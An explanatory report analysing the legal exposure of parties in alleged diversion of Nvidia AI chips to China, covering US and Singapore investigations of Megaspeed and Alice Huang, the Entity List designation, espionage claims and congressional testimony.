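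The November 2026 rule would make little difference to a single server, because eight H800 chips have a combined score of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the threshold.

### An H800 server imported without a licence in 2024

Shipping the same machine to China a year later would have been illegal. The main offender would be whoever shipped it, whether from the United States or from a place such as Taiwan. The shipper would be liable for a civil fine even if it did not know the shipment was illegal. To convict its managers, prosecutors would need evidence that they did know, such as false labels or a discussion of how to get around the October 2023 rule.

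The Chinese importer could be liable for ordering the shipment or helping with it. If it then sold the server to a data centre, the sale would be another unlicensed transfer. The data centre would commit an offence only if it used the server or rented it out while knowing about the illegal import. It might have inferred this from an unusually high price or missing paperwork.

Huawei would be further removed from the export of the servers. A cloud customer often doesn't know which physical server is doing its work, let alone how the server got there. Prosecutors would have to show that Huawei knew how the servers got there, and that sending work to a server over a network counts as "using" it. BIS's view of cloud services makes the second point uncertain.

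Whether an H800 was exported legally can therefore depend on its date of entry, which is missing from the financing records in The Korea Times. The date matters much less for the H100 and H200 servers that The Straits Times describes, because exporting either chip to China has always required a licence.

### An H100 server declared for Singapore and sent on to China

Until 19 November 2026, an exporter could usually send an H100 to Singapore without a licence unless the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. BIS introduced the licence requirement for these buyers in October 2023 and confirmed it in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times suggests that Chinese subsidiaries may have been able to buy chips without licences for about 18 months before the guidance, though Trump administration officials disputed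 this. Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) reports that lawyers regarded the guidance as a clarification of existing law. If they are right, a Singapore buyer's ownership could make an unlicensed sale illegal even if the server never left Singapore.

Suppose the buyer really was Singaporean. Sending the server on to China would still be a reexport that needed a licence, and the company that sent it would be the main offender. The position of the original seller depends on when the plan began:

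- If the buyer decided to resell the server months later, the original sale was lawful and the seller did nothing wrong.
- If the buyer planned to send it to China from the start and lied about it, the buyer also made a false statement. The seller was deceived and would be unlikely to face criminal charges.
- If the seller knew the server was going to China, or deliberately avoided finding out, the seller committed an offence too.

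The case against a seller would depend largely on the warning signs it had seen. In May 2025 BIS published a list of these signs, including a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022 and a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the servers. A seller that ignored several of them would find it hard to claim ignorance.

If the server later did work for Huawei in China and the data centre knew how the machine had arrived, the data centre would be liable, as with the illegally imported H800.

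### The suspicions about the Shenzhen data centre

The suspicions raised with Tesari's findings are export violations, conspiracy and smuggling. Prosecutors would have to prove something different for each.

| Suspicion | What prosecutors would have to prove | Facts missing in the Shenzhen case |
|---|---|---|
| Export violation | Somebody sent a controlled chip to China, or transferred one to Huawei, without a required licence | The chip's model, its date of entry, any licence, and whether Huawei received the hardware |
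| Conspiracy | Two or more people agreed to break the law, and usually that one of them took a step towards doing it | Messages or contracts showing the plan and who knew it was unlawful |
| Smuggling | Somebody knowingly sent goods out of the United States illegally, or handled them beforehand knowing of the plan | Whether the chips were ever in the United States |

The federal offence of smuggling is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. It covers goods leaving the United States, so it would not fit chips that went from a factory in Taiwan to Singapore and then to China. Prosecutors would charge that as an unlicensed reexport, which carries a longer maximum sentence. Officials also use the word loosely. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) refers to 17 defendants charged in connection with alleged semiconductor "smuggling", without distinguishing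 between the offences.

The most natural charge against an investor who never handled the chips would be conspiracy, which requires an agreement to do something illegal. The agreement with Huawei that Kang Wei reportedly saw signed was probably legal if it was for floor space or for time on lawfully imported H800s. Prosecutors would also need evidence that Alice Huang took part or knowingly helped, because owning part of Hexi would not be enough.

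Hexi's reported loan guarantee could fall under the ban on dealing in illegally exported goods, which includes financing them. Prosecutors would have to show that the loan paid for Nvidia servers, that somebody had brought those servers into China illegally, and that Hexi knew this. If the loan paid only for a building and its cooling system, the guarantee would not be an offence.

Prosecutors normally have five years to bring such charges. For a supply in December 2023, that gives them until December 2028.

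## What officials have found and how the accused reply

The US and Singapore are both investigating Megaspeed, the cloud company that Alice Huang used to run. Neither government mentioned Huawei or the Shenzhen data centre when it described its investigation in November 2026. No official has reported tracing any of Megaspeed's chips to Huawei.

### Two investigations of one company

The dates below come from *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), which Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published on 12 November, and from a joint statement that the Departments of Commerce and Justice issued on 16 November.

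| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into possible export violations | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open their own investigation into possible false declarations about servers |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; export-control agents visit Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Police interview her on the day of the visit, 24 June, and impound her passport |
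| After the June visit | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Police ask the US for help in getting information from Super Micro |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence that she committed offences over the declarations, warn her for giving inaccurate information and bar her from returning |

Commerce said it opened its investigation after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared. The two departments did not describe the activity, give the results of the June visit or name anyone who received chips from Megaspeed. They promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

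The visit probably could not have settled where the chips were. Officials make such checks to see whether goods are in the declared place and being used as declared. But the Singapore ministry says the servers in its case passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. If the US agents were interested in the same servers, they could have read Megaspeed's records and questioned its chief executive in Singapore, but they would have had to go to Malaysia to count the machines.

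Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in the same month that Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. The departments did not give the exact date of the request, so he may have spoken before it arrived.

YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cites trade records that put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia-based equipment from June 2024 to February 2026 at $4.8 billion or more. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Justice Department probes Alice Huang over Foreign Agents Registration Act*, Reuters later found contracts worth $13.3 billion for controlled Nvidia hardware in Megaspeed's internal records. Both figures could be correct, because a contract can cover equipment that never arrives, and the internal records may span a longer period. Megaspeed did not respond to Reuters' questions about the contracts.

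The trade records begin about six months after the alleged supply of computing power to Huawei in December 2023, so the equipment in them could not have provided that computing power. The records continue for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Some of the equipment recorded after that decision may have come from older orders or from other sellers, since most buyers get Nvidia's chips inside servers that other companies make.

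Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business", according to *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It also says Alice Huang officially left the company on 30 August 2025. The Singapore police still had her passport at that time.

The US investigation might extend to the Shenzhen chain. Reuters describes it as covering Megaspeed "and other companies", which Reuters does not name. In early December the Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia for help with the investigation. Nvidia's records could show whether it or its distributors supplied Century Longteng in 2023, and which chips they sent. But the terms of the subpoena are not public, and nothing suggests that investigators have asked about Century Longteng.

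Nvidia is not the focus of the investigation. On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not yet found evidence that the company or Jensen Huang had committed crimes.

### Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department

The departments used the joint statement partly to defend their work. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not identify any, and they praised Blanche and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, by name. They did not mention a dispute over how Commerce had treated its own investigators.

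According to YAC News, someone at the Commerce Department told the agents on the Megaspeed case in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had phoned Kessler some weeks earlier. The agents were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. The Justice Department later asked the bureau to pause its investigation and then took over.

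The order of events is grounds for suspecting that Teter's call led to the restriction but, as YAC News notes, does not prove it. A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book and had never asked them to pass anything on to Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter was offering information, asking what the rules required and trying to help prevent illegal transshipment, which means moving goods through a third country to hide their destination.

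In November Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the department. Members of both parties have accused Lutnick of failing to enforce export controls properly. Nvidia said it speaks with officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, and that it looked forward to "engaging with Congress on this matter".

The restrictions on investigators make the lack of official findings weaker evidence that Huawei received nothing, though they are not evidence that it received anything. An agent who cannot name Megaspeed to outsiders will struggle to ask a distributor or a data centre about particular servers. If the restrictions lasted for months, investigators may have missed records they would otherwise have found.

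### Why Singapore found insufficient evidence

The Singapore police suspected that companies had declared one destination for servers and sent them to another. To prove this, they would broadly need to show what a company declared, where the servers went, and that somebody knew the declaration was false. The declaration was in Singapore, but records of the servers' final destination were in other countries.

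The police therefore asked for help abroad, particularly with Super Micro, the US manufacturer that supplied relevant servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Super Micro "provided limited cooperation". Police and prosecutors raised this with US officials on 7 July 2025, and the police have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September. The ministry says it has received little information or help regarding the company.

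The police could not establish an offence with the records they had, and they lacked some records they considered important. Their finding of insufficient evidence is therefore less favourable to Alice Huang than it might sound, though the missing records are not necessarily incriminating.

The two governments also describe their cooperation differently. The US departments say their agents made the June visit with Singaporean officials, and call it an "enforcement action". Singapore calls it a voluntary check and says it first learned then of US interest in Megaspeed. By then the US had been investigating for at least six months, and Singapore for four. On 16 November Singapore said the two governments had agreed to continue their discussions.

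According to the police, Alice Huang knowingly gave them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February 2026 and barred her from coming back. She left that day. Taiwan has also barred her, according to the headline of Stan (2026), *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal*. A stern warning is not a conviction, and no court has tested the police's conclusion. If the police were right, investigators would have reason to check anything she told them about her role in Hexi against documents, but giving inaccurate information about Megaspeed would not be evidence that she had a hidden interest in the Shenzhen data centre.

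Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it also charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud in buying servers. The ministry did not connect those charges to Megaspeed.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so Huawei's use of a server would not in itself be an offence there. The server's destination would matter if it showed that a declaration was false. Investigators could therefore find evidence about Huawei, but only if the servers had gone from Malaysia to a site that Huawei used.

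### The grounds for blacklisting Megaspeed

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were taking part in diverting advanced computing equipment or would start to.

That wording is weaker than an accusation. Under the export regulations, officials can list a company that has taken part in activities against US interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Here they relied on the risk. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. A committee of officials from Commerce and other departments made the decision. They need reasonable cause based on specific facts but do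 not have to prove a case in court.

Officials may have chosen this wording because they could not show that any chips had been diverted. Or they may have had stronger evidence and withheld it while the Justice Department pursued its criminal case. The text of the rule is consistent with both explanations.

Commerce posted its decision to blacklist Megaspeed hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and about 17 months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. New evidence might explain the timing, or two weeks of intense public attention might. Megaspeed has said it complies with all US and local laws on shipments of advanced technology.

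All seven listed companies are in South-East Asia. The Chinese companies Hexi, Century Longteng and Shenzhen Yifeng are not listed. Their omission is only weak evidence that officials had no concerns about the Shenzhen data centre, because sending advanced chips to a company in China already requires a licence, so listing them would have had less effect. The rule supports the account that Megaspeed grew out of the games company 7Road, since it gives "7Road International" as another name for the Megaspeed companies in Singapore and Thailand.

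Malaysia's trade ministry responded the next day, saying officials would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, rent them space or provide services to them (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Malaysian operators may have some of the best evidence about diversion. Comparing the serial numbers of servers shipped to Malaysia with those still in its data centres would show which machines were missing. But a missing server could have gone anywhere, so investigators would still have to find it in Shenzhen or show that Huawei had used it elsewhere.

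### The suspicion of espionage

The claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence comes mainly from unnamed officials. According to *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that she had been "found to be passing intelligence" to China. The Associated Press dates the report of the affair to 8 November, so the Times may have published more than one article.

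Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations against Huang. Two people familiar with the matter told the news agency that US agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They said the evidence so far suggested she was probably an asset, someone who shared information, rather than a fully trained spy. Beijing rejects the allegation that she is a spy. Reuters has been unable to reach her.

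A trained spy normally works for an intelligence service and carries out its instructions, whereas an asset may be a businessperson who occasionally answers an official's questions, perhaps for money or to stay on good terms with the government. The information an asset passes on could be anything from a trade secret to gossip about a conference.

On 24 November officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence privately briefed staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees. According to the Times, the officials "did not dispute" that Alice Huang had gathered information for China, but said there was no evidence that the Ministry of State Security had directed her to begin the affair. Some US officials reportedly still regard her as a spy, while others consider her ties to Chinese intelligence "more circumstantial". The Wall Street Journal reported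 that officials did not believe she had passed on any "intelligence of significance".

Both newspapers described the same briefing, so their agreement is good evidence of what the officials told the staff but adds little evidence that the officials were right. The briefing left out the most sensitive intelligence about her, as well as a classified memo, overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, on the relationship. The full evidence could be stronger or weaker than these reports suggest.

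The officials reportedly called her husband, Kang Wei, a "more significant" figure. They said he was a Chinese intelligence asset who was often in touch with the Ministry of State Security. Reuters could not reach him for comment that week.

This is the espionage claim most closely connected to the Shenzhen data centre, because Kang reportedly held a senior post at the centre's parent company and attended the signing of the agreement with Huawei. If the claim is true, Chinese officials may have known about the project through him. But the claim would not show that they arranged the project or that Nvidia chips were involved. A businessman who built data centres with local governments would have had many ordinary reasons to deal with Huawei.

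John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, first spoke publicly about the case on 5 December. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports*, Ratcliffe described how several agencies had tracked Alice Huang. When an interviewer asked about her links to the Ministry of State Security, he replied that Chinese law requires "any Chinese national" to share information with the government. That requirement applies equally to more than a billion people, so it is hardly evidence about her.

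Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said US agencies had picked up communications involving Huang under Section 702, a law that lets them monitor foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. The messages may have mentioned her only in passing, or she may have been the person the agencies were monitoring. If the messages included her business correspondence, they might show what she knew about the agreement with Huawei, but nobody has reported that they do.

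### The foreign-agent investigation

On 6 December CBS News, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Justice Department was separately investigating whether Alice Huang had illegally acted as a foreign agent. Prosecutors have not charged her with any crime. China's foreign ministry called claims that she was a foreign agent "baseless".

The FBI is reportedly considering two laws, neither of which requires prosecutors to show that anyone stole a secret. The Foreign Agents Registration Act broadly requires people to register if they do political or publicity work in the US for foreign interests. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the US under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general.

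Both laws concern what a person does in the United States, so they do not fit the Huawei allegation well. A loan guarantee for a data centre in Shenzhen, or a contract signed there, would not normally be covered. Section 951 might apply if Alice Huang had gone to California to obtain chips on Chinese officials' instructions. Prosecutors would need evidence of those instructions, and a conviction would not show that the chips went to Huawei.

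She could also have broken export law to make money, without working for any government. The two investigations could therefore have opposite results, and evidence from one does not prove the allegation in the other.

### What Jensen Huang and his lawyer told Congress

House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private on 1 December, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He gave Congress details of the affair and said his attorneys had advised him he did not have to disclose it on a government form connected with security clearance. Such forms normally ask about close contacts with foreign citizens. Ratcliffe said Jensen Huang should have disclosed the relationship.

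This testimony is about whether he followed the rules for people with access to government secrets. He could have broken them even if all of Nvidia's chips had gone to lawful buyers. Reuters' report on the testimony, carried in The Jerusalem Post, does not mention Huawei or the Shenzhen data centre.

Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that he had not known Alice Huang was Jensen Huang's girlfriend, and he contradicted his chief executive on other important points. Reuters had earlier reported that Jensen Huang misled Teter and Nvidia's marketing chief about the affair. If Teter's testimony is accurate, he did not know about the relationship when he contacted Commerce about the case involving Megaspeed, the company Alice Huang ran. That would make it less likely that he was trying to protect her, though he could still have been protecting Nvidia's sales.

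After Teter's interview, Nvidia announced further measures to strengthen its national-security safeguards. Its public replies have mostly concerned Megaspeed and its dealings with officials. Nvidia could probably best help clarify whether Huawei used Nvidia computing power by publishing what it knows about Century Longteng's purchases.

### Huawei's conviction and the missing replies

In November 2026, a US jury found Huawei guilty of bank fraud and of conspiring to steal trade secrets, according to PBS News' *U.S. jury finds Chinese tech giant Huawei guilty of conspiracy* (2026). Prosecutors had also accused the company of doing business in countries under US sanctions and of making false statements to officials. Huawei had pleaded not guilty.

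The case concerned other conduct. Prosecutors brought the trade-secret charges in February 2020, almost four years before the alleged supply of Nvidia computing power and before Century Longteng existed. The verdict may make people more willing to believe that Huawei would break US law, but the allegation about Shenzhen hardly depends on that, because renting lawfully imported Nvidia servers was probably legal in December 2023.

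Huawei is not known to have replied to the claim about the data centre. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because it has just lost a criminal trial and has good reason to say as little as possible about American technology, whether or not it used any. Alice Huang is not known to have replied either, and with two US investigations open, her lawyers would probably advise her not to.

Century Huatong may be better placed to answer, because it now owns all of Century Longteng and should have access to its contracts and equipment lists. Century Huatong, Nvidia and Century Litong did not respond when Reuters asked about servers at other sites, The Korea Times reports. Those questions were about the financing records, which mostly concern Shanghai, so none of the three companies is known to have refused to say what was in the Shenzhen data centre.
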